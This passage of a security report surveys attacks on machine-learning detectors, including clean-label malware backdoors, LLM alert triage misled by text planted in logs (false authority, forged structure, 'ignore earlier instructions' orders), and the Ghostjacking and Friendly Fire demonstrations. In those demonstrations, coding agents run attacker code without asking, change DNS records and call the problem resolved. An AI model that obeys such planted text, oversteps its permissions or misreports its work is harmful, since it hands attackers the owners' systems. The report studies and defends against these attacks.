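Retraining helps against drift, but attackers can supply some of the new files it uses. Severi and colleagues studied how an attacker could plant a backdoor this way. Security companies train on huge numbers of files from threat-sharing services, where anyone can upload a program. Several antivirus engines label each upload, so the attacker cannot choose the labels. The attack is therefore "clean-label", meaning that it uses only correctly labelled files.

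The attacker gives harmless programs the same unusual combination of feature values (the watermark) and uploads them. A classifier that learns from these files then tends to score malware as harmless if it carries the watermark. Severi and colleagues chose the watermark with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a particular score up or down. SHAP was designed to explain a model's decisions, but here the attacker uses it to find the most influential features.

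In the most favourable case for the attacker, who could set any feature, 6,000 watermarked files were placed among 600,000 training files (1%). The poisoned LightGBM model then recognised less than 3% of the watermarked malware that a clean model had detected. The watermark used only 8 of the 2,351 features. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the company's normal tests would not reveal the poisoning. With 1,500 poisoned files, the model still missed more than half of the watermarked malware.

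Real files restrict the attacker much more. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could edit just 17 of the features in arbitrary Windows programs. Using those features and 1% poisoning, an attacker who practised on a different model, without access to the target, reduced detection of watermarked malware to about 55%. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous watermark, detection fell by about 11 percentage points, or by 40 points with 4% poisoning. Watermarking also broke some of the malware, and 61% to 66% of the successfully watermarked samples still worked in a sandbox test. All of these attackers knew which features the classifier used, information a company can keep private.

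At the 1% level, the watermarks with the strongest effect were also the easiest to find. A defence that looked for unusual files using only the 32 most important features removed all 6,000 poisoned files for the two strongest kinds of watermark, along with 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones. It removed about 200 poisoned files for a third kind, which copied combinations of values common in real benign software. However, with 17 editable features, models poisoned with this third kind still detected 83% to 85% of the marked malware.

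Later research covered both defences and attacks. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) proposes a defence that does not depend on the type of classifier, and *PBP* (2024) aims to remove a backdoor after training. On the attack side, *RAMP* (2026) develops a way to strengthen clean-label backdoors, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines the same trade-off between effect and detectability. Researchers evidently still considered the problem open in late 2026.

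### Network traffic that still has to work

A network intrusion detector usually scores a flow, meaning all the packets in one connection, by features such as its duration and average packet size. Many experiments alter these numbers directly. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the best-known formula for doing so:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

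Here x is the list of features, ∇J is the gradient of the model's error with respect to those features, and ε is the size of the change. Every feature moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error. This can produce a combination of values that no real flow could have. For example, a flow with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet could have its average lowered to 450 and its total raised to 5,050.

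*PLAA* (2026) creates or modifies the packets of a flow one at a time, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program earns reward when the detector becomes more likely to call the traffic benign, and loses reward when the changes damage the attack. One measure of damage is how far the traffic rate departs from the original, because an attack that floods a server stops working if it becomes too slow. This is a better design than editing features, but the penalty discourages broken attacks without ruling them out, so a researcher still has to send the altered traffic to a test server and see whether it harms the server.

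Live traffic adds another difficulty, because attackers can change only the packets they send and cannot take any back. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an earlier attack that predicts the feature values of the unfinished flow and uses them to choose the next permitted change. Its evasion rate was at least 64.2% against most of the classifiers its designers tested. Functional traffic can therefore evade detectors in the laboratory, at least when the attacker can train against a suitable model beforehand. The paper also describes an attack that never queries its target and changes features to which several families of models are sensitive. This is closer to the situation of an outsider who cannot see an organisation's alerts.

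### Network defenders trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train defenders that choose actions during a simulated attack. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes one widely used simulator, CAGE 2, which has 13 computers in three parts of a network. The attacker starts among the users' computers and must take over several machines to reach the operational target. The defender receives 52 bits of information, four for each computer, while a real SOC works with far richer and messier telemetry.

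*Trident* (2026) automatically generated attack strategies and tested defenders against them in two simulators, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. In CAGE 4, the score of one defender built on a graph neural network fell from −202 against the default attacker to −2,084 against the generated attacks, and another's fell from −171 to −1,717. The CyberWheel defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36. Defenders that do well against a simulator's default attacker can therefore do very badly against a different one, as MalConv did on an unfamiliar toolchain.

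*Trident*'s headline figure, an average "degradation" of 628% in CAGE 4, is less informative because percentage loss depends on the starting score. The defender with the smallest percentage loss, 138%, ended with the worst score, −2,242, because it had started at −941. CAGE 4 points also don't translate directly into stolen data or disabled machines. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the benchmark itself, including its reference defenders and the published tables of results. *Trident* is good evidence that the simulated defenders are fragile, but it cannot show how often an attacker would defeat one on a real network.

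### How closely laboratory attacks resemble real ones

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradient calculations or the kind of optimised inputs that researchers create. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

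This supports their title, but the sample contains only pages that scored close to the threshold. An attacker who carefully optimised a page would aim for a confident "benign" score, and a page that received one would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found some cases of evasion and poisoning in practice, though fewer than ordinary security incidents. Outside researchers also bypassed Cylance's commercial malware classifier in 2019.

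Real detectors usually consist of more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The early layers block attackers who send large numbers of test messages, and the system delays its final decision, so the attacker learns little from each attempt. Experiments on a single model may therefore overstate how easily an attacker would get past a complete system. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that 78 of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 considered only deep learning.

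Research papers also tend to measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the detector, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

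An attacker's chance of gaining full knowledge of a model depends on where the model runs. Some malware classifiers run on customers' computers, so a determined attacker can get a copy and study it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot inspect or query an organisation's network detector, and argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the possibility that an attacker could do without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best.

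By this standard, Canale's 16.8% applies to an unusually well-informed attacker, and the 1% for copied benign bytes is closer to what an attacker could achieve by guessing. An attacker can write new malware without knowing anything about the classifier, and the model that Canale did not retrain missed between 4% and 30% of the malware from new families.

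## Experiments on language models that triage security alerts

The classifiers in the previous section judge a file or a connection mostly by its own features. A language model that triages alerts also uses context, such as an engineer's working hours or the reason someone gave for requesting emergency access. Attackers can write some of that context, so they may be able to mislead the model with words alone. To measure an attacker's effect, it helps to know first how many alerts about real attacks the model closes when nobody is trying to mislead it.

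### Recall within ten false alarms a day

Canale built a simulated organisation modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The organisation has 200 employees with 343 devices, 23 services running on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that together record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every event that belongs to one, so testers can see exactly which attacks a system finds. In one type, an engineer uses emergency access to reach user data when there is no emergency. The simulator also adds legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as emergency access during a real outage and large nightly backups.

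The main measure is recall within ten false positives a day, which is the share of attacks found by going through a system's alerts from the highest score to the lowest until false positives exceed that limit. Applying the same limit to every system changes the ranking a great deal. Fixed rules that match known attack patterns find 73% of the attacks overall but raise 4,640 false positives a day, and they find no attacks within the limit of ten.

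Combining weak signals works better. In one of Canale's methods, every person, device and service has a risk r between 0 and 1, and each new signal about it changes r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

where w is the weight of the signal. Two signals that each weigh 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Rules that fire often count for less, because w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 weighs 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times a day. The risk halves every six hours, so old signals soon stop mattering. This method found 49% of the attacks within ten false alarms a day.

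### Attacks that disappear from the queue

Canale then sent every alert from this method to a language model, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the person's role and usual hours. The model returned a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and a confidence score. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. The scored part of the test lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks, of which the detection method had found 39.

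| Triage | False alarms a day | Alerts that concern an attack | Attacks that still have an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 57% | 39 of 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 88% | 22 of 73 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 88% | 27 of 73 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but flash-lite, the smaller model, left 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%) without any alert, and Gemini 4 left 12 (31%). The simulator had planted a few crude instructions in the logs, but in a separate test such text changed almost no verdicts, so the missed attacks are essentially the models' ordinary mistakes.

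Analysts would find these mistakes hard to notice, because nearly nine in ten of the alerts that reach them concern an attack and the queue leaves out the alerts that triage wrongly closed. The worked example in the first section assumed that triage wrongly closes 5% of true alerts, or about one attack every two days. At the rates in this test, the same SOC would miss three or four detected attacks every day.

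More information helped flash-lite catch more attacks. Without the background about people and devices, its recall fell from 30% to 21%. When it could search the logs, its recall rose to 47%, but it let through 18.7 false alarms a day instead of 2.7. Canale also simulated what happens when the verdicts trigger a response. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, took a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks. Two of its 16 daily actions disrupted legitimate work, for instance by isolating an engineer during an outage.

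### Searches that find nothing

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how triage goes wrong. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded telemetry through a working SIEM. The model starts with a single alert, decides what to search for, and either dismisses the alert or passes it to an analyst. The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and included no attempts to manipulate the model.

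Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the investigation, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest ran up to three searches before answering. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the other four used more computation and missed between about 51% and 70%. The study counted alerts, not whole attacks, so the closest comparison in Canale's test is the share of attack alerts that the models closed, which was 36% for Gemini 4 and 53% for flash-lite. The models and logs differ, but in both studies the model wrongly closed at least a third of the attack alerts.

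Many of the errors followed searches that returned no records. In investigations that searched step by step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five approaches, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample. Finding no records therefore gave no indication of whether an alert was harmless, but it nearly always led to a dismissal. The search may have covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

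Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One approach, in which the model reviewed its first answer, corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another, in which the model wrote questions to check its answer, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first approach, 74 of the 95 changes happened without any new record, so the model was usually reinterpreting the records it already had.

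Tsegai and colleagues designed a replacement called AIDA. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common approaches.

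There are two reasons to be careful with this result. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone found the same 92.6% of attack alerts as the full system and used less than a fifth of the text. Most of the improvement in recall therefore seems to come from how that agent investigates, while the other two mainly reduced false alarms. The attack alerts in the sample were also unusually easy to separate from the benign ones, because two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have found 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. This would be useless in most organisations, where failed web requests are common and usually harmless. AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks, but in the main test it missed four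 of the five attack alerts that came from neither of the two large web scans.

### Text planted in log fields

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied an attacker who has no password or network access and can only send traffic that the organisation will log. The attacker knows that a language model will probably read the log entry at some point, but doesn't know the model's instructions.

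The experiment used synthetic logs, with 120 malicious and 80 benign entries in each condition. For every malicious entry, the researchers added text to one field that an attacker could write. They compared four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign
- a false claim of authority, in which the text appears to come from a SOC administrator who has approved the entry
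- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- a direct order made to look like encoded data

The model had to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination ran without a defence and with each of three defences, making 48 conditions. The first defence marked every field as untrusted data. The second also filtered out suspicious phrases. The third marked the fields and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers. The table gives the success rates for the two kinds of text that often worked.

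| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked and filtered | Marked, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
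| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never got a malicious entry classified as benign, with or without defences, and had only a small effect on the other two tasks, at most 15%. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked. These two failures are a rough control for the classification task. GPT-4o mini evidently recognised the entries as malicious when the added text had no effect, so the false claims of authority very probably caused the 68%.

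Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as corrupted if it left out the attack, played it down or reached a harmless conclusion. They report that forged structure never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary, so a monitor looking for that word would miss the corruption. However, the example they print does not fit this finding, because it says the traffic "has been classified as benign". The 96% figure is high, but it depends on how they scored free text.

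Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defence. This average makes the defence look better than it is, because half of the conditions use direct or disguised orders, which rarely work even without a defence. For the two kinds of text in the table, the average fell from 51% to 24%. An attacker who chose the best text for each task would still have succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommended responses. But in classification, false claims of authority worked more often with fixed answers than with marked fields alone, and the gap of 18 percentage points is probably too large to be chance.

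The experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and such results age quickly. Pandey and Bhujang showed this with a simple program that imitated a language model's answers, based on earlier research into prompt injection. The program predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification without defenses, but the actual success rate was zero.

Other models differ widely in how often they follow instructions planted in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models that read cloud logs and could carry out repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed 0% of the planted commands, the lowest share, and Llama 3.3 70B executed 86.2%, the highest. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) also planted instructions in fields such as the browser text, with success rates of up to 88%, according to Canale. Instructions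 planted in logs therefore remain a problem in general, even if some models now ignore them.

Attackers may also have goals other than getting an alert closed. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists decoy investigations and attempts to keep an agent from reaching any conclusion. Planted text could succeed by wasting analysts' time, and the success rates above would not include such cases.

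### An attacker who tries again

Canale first tested fixed orders of the same general kind by comparing the same simulated period with and without the planted text. Even with the text in every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed only one attack because of it, and Gemini 4 closed none.

The next test used an adaptive attacker and covered 46 attacks in which the attacker controls some text, such as the name of their own program or the reason given for emergency access. A second language model proposed text for those fields, saw only the verdict, and tried again if the attack was still under suspicion. It had up to eight attempts against flash-lite and up to four against Gemini 4, where the budget ran out after 28 attacks.

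| Target | Closed with no planted text | Others closed after 1 attempt | After 4 attempts | After 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 10 of 27 (37%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | not tested |

The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a program name suggesting that the reliability team had authorised a debugging session, or a request for emergency access that mentioned routine maintenance and a ticket number.

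The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k from the theory section assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success as the first. It predicts success rates of about 87% for flash-lite after eight attempts and 52% for Gemini 4 after four, but the measured rates were 56% and 17%. Against Gemini 4, 20 attacks failed on the first attempt and on all three later ones. If each of those 60 later attempts had a one-in-six chance of success, all of them would fail in fewer than one in 50,000 experiments. Against flash-lite, 21 attacks failed on the first attempt and 9 of them succeeded within the next seven, or about 8% per attempt, compared with 22% on the first.

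The chance of success evidently depends on the attack. Some activities have an innocent explanation that the model accepts almost at once, and others look bad whatever the attacker writes. Repeated testing can show a defender which kinds of alert are easy to explain away. However, the sample is small. With 6 successes in 27, the true first-attempt rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 42%, and the range for Gemini 4 is similar, so the test does not show that Gemini 4 is harder to fool on the first try. The attacker was also weak, because flash-lite itself wrote the cover stories. A better model might have written stories that worked for the remaining attacks.

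However, the attacker saw every verdict, which an outsider normally cannot. Retrying on a live system is also risky, because the model classified the activity as malicious in most attempts (85% against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4), and each of those would have sent an alert to an analyst.

Canale, like Pandey and Bhujang, found that plain orders work badly and plausible claims of authority work better. The two studies' texts differed somewhat, however. The false claims of authority given to GPT-4o mini also asked for a particular verdict, so they were partly orders, which may explain why marking the fields as data cut their success in classification from 68% to 15%. Canale's models had a similar warning from the start, but cover stories still got through, which fits the argument in the theory section.

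The studies differ on how well a model recognises attacks when the planted text fails or is absent. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, GPT-4o mini classified none of the malicious entries as benign when the planted text was only a direct order. The newer Gemini models closed 14% and 41% of Canale's attacks with no planted text. The difference is most likely due to the types of attack. Pandey and Bhujang used templates for attacks such as database injection and password guessing, which leave obvious traces in a log entry. Many of Canale's attacks use legitimate tools in the wrong circumstances, so the model has to decide whether an explanation is true, and a cover story is most useful to an attacker in those cases.

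### Fixed limits on what the model may close

An organisation can restrict which alerts the model may close. Canale tested a fixed rule under which a benign verdict closes an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9. In the first triage test, the rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. It also reduced the adaptive attacker's success against flash-lite after eight attempts from 56% to 30%. The rule can still fail when an attacker's story is convincing enough to make the model confident in a wrong verdict.

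The complete system that Canale recommends uses the rule together with better detection:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program trying to break out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
2. The other signals add to the risk of a person, device or service, and 40% of each signal's weight also spreads to whatever is linked to it. A signal about a laptop therefore raises the risk of its owner.
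3. Every alert with a risk of at least 0.9 goes to analysts before the model sees it.
4. Gemini 4 examines the remaining alerts and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulated worlds, detection found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and 25 depended on it. The model, Gemini 4, reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 25. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. The model lost 4 of the 128 attacks detected in three new worlds, which were generated after the design was final.

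This is much better than losing 31% to 44%, but the rule in step 3 explains little of the improvement. When Canale replayed the same alerts and recorded answers without step 1, step 3 or the confidence limit, the model still lost only 4 of the 127 attacks. It had closed many alerts about real attacks, but risk spreads to linked people and devices, so one attack usually raises several alerts, and the model rarely closed them all. On one of the worlds, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection method and 67% with the linked one, with the same number of false alarms.

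Sending high-risk alerts to people first changes no decisions in this system, because the fixed rule's limits would stop the model from closing them anyway. It cuts calls to the model by 19% and gets the most urgent alerts to analysts without waiting for the model's answer. This routing is also easy to check, and it depends on the detectors' risk score rather than the model's self-reports, so an attacker cannot bypass it with persuasive text. The attacker would have to evade the detectors to keep the risk score low.

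The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the complete system and failed each time. These seven were among the eight attacks, out of the 25 that depended on the model, that included text the attacker could write. Twice the attacker got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert about the same attack remained. The system missed the eighth attack without any planted text when Canale ran the model again, because Gemini 4 can give different answers to the same input. Seven attempts are too few to rule out a success rate of around a third.

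A much larger weakness is in the detection rules, which are separate from the language model and had been tuned on 16 of the 26 attack types. On the first three worlds, the complete system found 88% of the attacks of those types but only 17% (14 of 81) of the attacks of the other ten types. Most of the unfamiliar attacks never raised an alert, so limits on the model could not help catch them.

### A reward that favoured closing alerts

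Organisations that cannot send their logs to an outside company may prefer to train their own small model. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Canale trained it first on labelled examples (supervised training), then with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. In GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same alert, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

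The simulator knows which alerts are real, so a program could calculate the reward automatically. Leaving aside the part for citing the right evidence, it was:

| Verdict | Reward if the alert is an attack | Reward if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

This looks cautious, since closing an attack is the worst outcome in the table. But suppose the chance that an alert is an attack is p. The average rewards are then:

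- benign: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p
- needs review: p × 0.5 = 0.5p
- malicious: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing earns a higher expected reward than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means p < 0.4. In that range it also earns more than "malicious". A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack, and hardly any SOC would want that. "Needs review" is the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5.

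Canale left ten attack types out of the training examples to test how training affected the model's handling of new kinds of attack. Four of the ten produced alerts that reached triage, and the test used those alerts.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 2% | 13% | 89% |
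| One epoch, then GRPO (4 runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
| The same with a larger penalty (2 runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

After every GRPO run, the model closed more attack alerts than it had before. By contrast, a second epoch of supervised training made the model much safer and let through at most a few more false alarms.

The reward plausibly explains why the model closed unfamiliar attack alerts, but the experiment does not prove it. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack and c is the penalty for closing an attack, closing has a higher expected reward than review when p < 1/(1.5 + c). Raising c from 1 to 5 lowers this limit from 40% to about 15%, so the model should have closed fewer attacks. In one run, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts it closed fell from 57% to 43%, but in the other it rose from 68% to 70%.

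Part of the reason is that GRPO compares eight answers to the same alert and divides the differences between their rewards by how much the rewards vary. If seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it, a larger penalty for closing it increases the differences and the variation by the same factor, so a penalty of 5 produces the same training step as a penalty of 1. The model also learned from few examples, because in most groups all eight answers earned the same reward, leaving no difference to learn from.

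When training included all the attack types, however, GRPO lowered the share of attack alerts wrongly closed in the test, from 27% for the supervised model to 16%. Canale suggests that the reward may pull a model towards a certain rate of closures, whether it starts above or below that rate. This fits the calculation, but only one run supports the idea that the reward can lower the rate.

The trained models had another flaw that made fixed limits less effective. All their training examples stated a confidence of 0.9, so they reported 0.9 with every answer and never triggered the confidence limit. In the complete system, a supervised model trained for one epoch missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. The model trained for two epochs missed none, but it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

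### From simulated logs to real ones

Canale's two-day simulations contain about 49 attacks a day in an organisation of 200 people, far more than real organisations of that size see. Almost every alert left after triage therefore concerns an attack. With one attack a day, a system with 61% recall and 5.8 false alarms a day would find about one attack for every ten false alarms. The share of detected attacks that the model closes should depend less on how common attacks are, so it is a better guide than the quality of the queue left after triage. That share still depends on how closely the invented attacks resemble legitimate work.

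The simulated organisation also has complete logs and a record of who owns each device. The full system relies heavily on the links between devices and owners, but real records have gaps. Canale tried the detection methods, without a language model, on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include the activity of a team hired to simulate an attack. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one combination of methods detected any of the attack activity. It raised one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. This was a hard test because the records come from one source and have no list of devices and owners, but many organisations have systems that they monitor no better.

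Synthetic log entries have a similar problem, because real logging software shortens long fields, changes special characters and adds its own details. Pandey and Bhujang point out that this could make planted text weaker or stronger. Shortening a field might remove a false claim of authority, or it might remove the suspicious part of the request and leave the claim. An organisation can find out which happens only by sending test entries through its own logging system.

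## Demonstrations against security agents that can act

Misleading text can make a language model give wrong advice, such as to close a real alert. If the model runs inside an agent with credentials and tools, the same kind of text can lead the agent to change settings or run programs for an attacker. In 2026, researchers demonstrated this on products that many companies use, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. They tested general-purpose agents on security and engineering work, not products built for a SOC.

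### From a misleading text to a compromise

In these attacks, the agent reads text an attacker wrote, accepts it as part of the task, and acts on it using access its owner gave it. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to investigate the odd web request from the first section and fix the cause. In the log entry, the attacker has described a fault in the site's settings and a way to correct it. An agent that can only search logs would probably repeat this advice to the analyst, but one that can edit the settings might make the change itself.

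The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent uses its own credentials. Other security tools are unlikely to raise an alert, because a permitted account is making a permitted change.

Many agents reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers the agent a list of tools. Some only read data, for example by searching a log, while others make changes, such as deleting a record.

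### Ghostjacking and the record of a blocked request

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, presented an attack it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON 34 security conference on 9 August 2026. One version uses Cloudflare's firewall, which blocks suspicious web requests before they reach a customer's site. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the firewall logs each blocked request word for word, including any text the sender put in it. An analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent treated the planted text as a real finding and changed the domain's DNS records, which direct browsers and mail servers to the right machines, to fix the supposed problem. The attacker could then reroute the site's visitors and email, while the agent reported the issue as resolved.

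When the firewall blocked the request, it also wrote the attacker's text to a log that the agent would later read. The attack also needed an agent with enough access. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet used Cursor, an AI code editor, with permission to read Cloudflare's records and change its settings. Tenet says the attack works on Cloudflare's recommended configuration. SecurityWeek connects that recommendation to the firewall rule that blocks and logs requests, so the recommendation may not cover the agent's permission to change settings.

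The Cloudflare attack also succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* report this rate but not the number of trials. If Tenet made ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the range would be about 82% to 95%.

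In Shah's LogJack tests, described in the previous section, the same model executed none of the commands planted in cloud logs. The two teams used different texts, tools and tasks, so both results can be right. A model's good result in one test is therefore weak evidence that it will resist different text in another setup.

Tenet's other two demonstrations used Datadog, which collects logs and performance data, and Sentry, which collects reports of software errors. Websites send reports to both services with keys that often appear in the sites' public code, and anyone who copies a key can submit a false report. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check Datadog for errors, the agent followed a false report and ran the attacker's code, which stole cloud credentials.

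In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's own agent, Seer, analysed the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent such as Cursor then accepted that finding and ran the attacker's code. A second agent adds little protection if it accepts the first one's conclusion without checking its source.

Tenet also had one AI agent write an attack against another. The two ran in separate sessions with no shared memory, and each refusal revealed more about the wording the target would accept. The attacker could read the target's replies, whereas Canale's adaptive attacker, in the previous section, saw only a verdict after each attempt.

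Tenet identified at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare setup that might be open to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine claims that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable, but appears to base this on its figures for how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company can use either product without letting an agent read its logs and change its settings.

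Tenet reported the attacks to all three vendors in June. It says they fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying problem on their side. Tenet is the only source for this. It describes only one specific fix. After Tenet reported an earlier attack that used false error reports, Sentry added a filter for the exact text used in the test, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. An attacker could probably get past such a filter by rewording the text.

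Tenet has a commercial interest in the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Tenet's product as trying to stop an agent's harmful action before it happens, and Tenet calls this kind of control "the real fix". The company also gives away a tool that restricts Cursor and Claude Code. Outside researchers would need the number of trials and the full setup to check the nine-in-ten figure.

### Friendly Fire and a hidden program in reviewed code

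In Ghostjacking, the agent read text from a log. Friendly Fire demonstrated a similar attack through source code. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published it in July 2026 at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that opposes rushing AI agents into critical infrastructure. They added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic locations, and gave the copy to coding agents. The library's own code did not start the program, so simply using the library would not have run it.

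The researchers asked each agent to test the library's security. The library's documentation recommended a security check that appeared to use well-known tools but started the hidden program. Other added files made the program look as though it came from harmless source code. The agents judged the check safe and useful, and ran it without asking the user. The attacker's code then ran on the machine hosting the agent.

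| Agent | Versions | Models | Operating mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | auto-mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | auto-review |

Both operating modes use an AI classifier to decide which commands need a person's approval. Users choose these modes so that an agent can work for a long time without constant interruptions. The researchers ran both agents on Linux without plugins or special configuration.

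AI Now calls the task a review, but "security testing" arguably invites an agent to run programs. The agents might have behaved differently if the user had asked them only to read the code. Even so, a user who asks for a security test does not expect the agent to run an unknown program from the suspect code.

The planted documentation presented the harmful step as ordinary project work. The maintainer of another project instead hid a direct order in its code telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the order and stopped, but other agents did not. These results fit the triage experiments, in which plausible context was more effective than direct orders.

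In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Claude Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly about prompt injection, neither found any, so asking a model to check for planted text is not a reliable safeguard.

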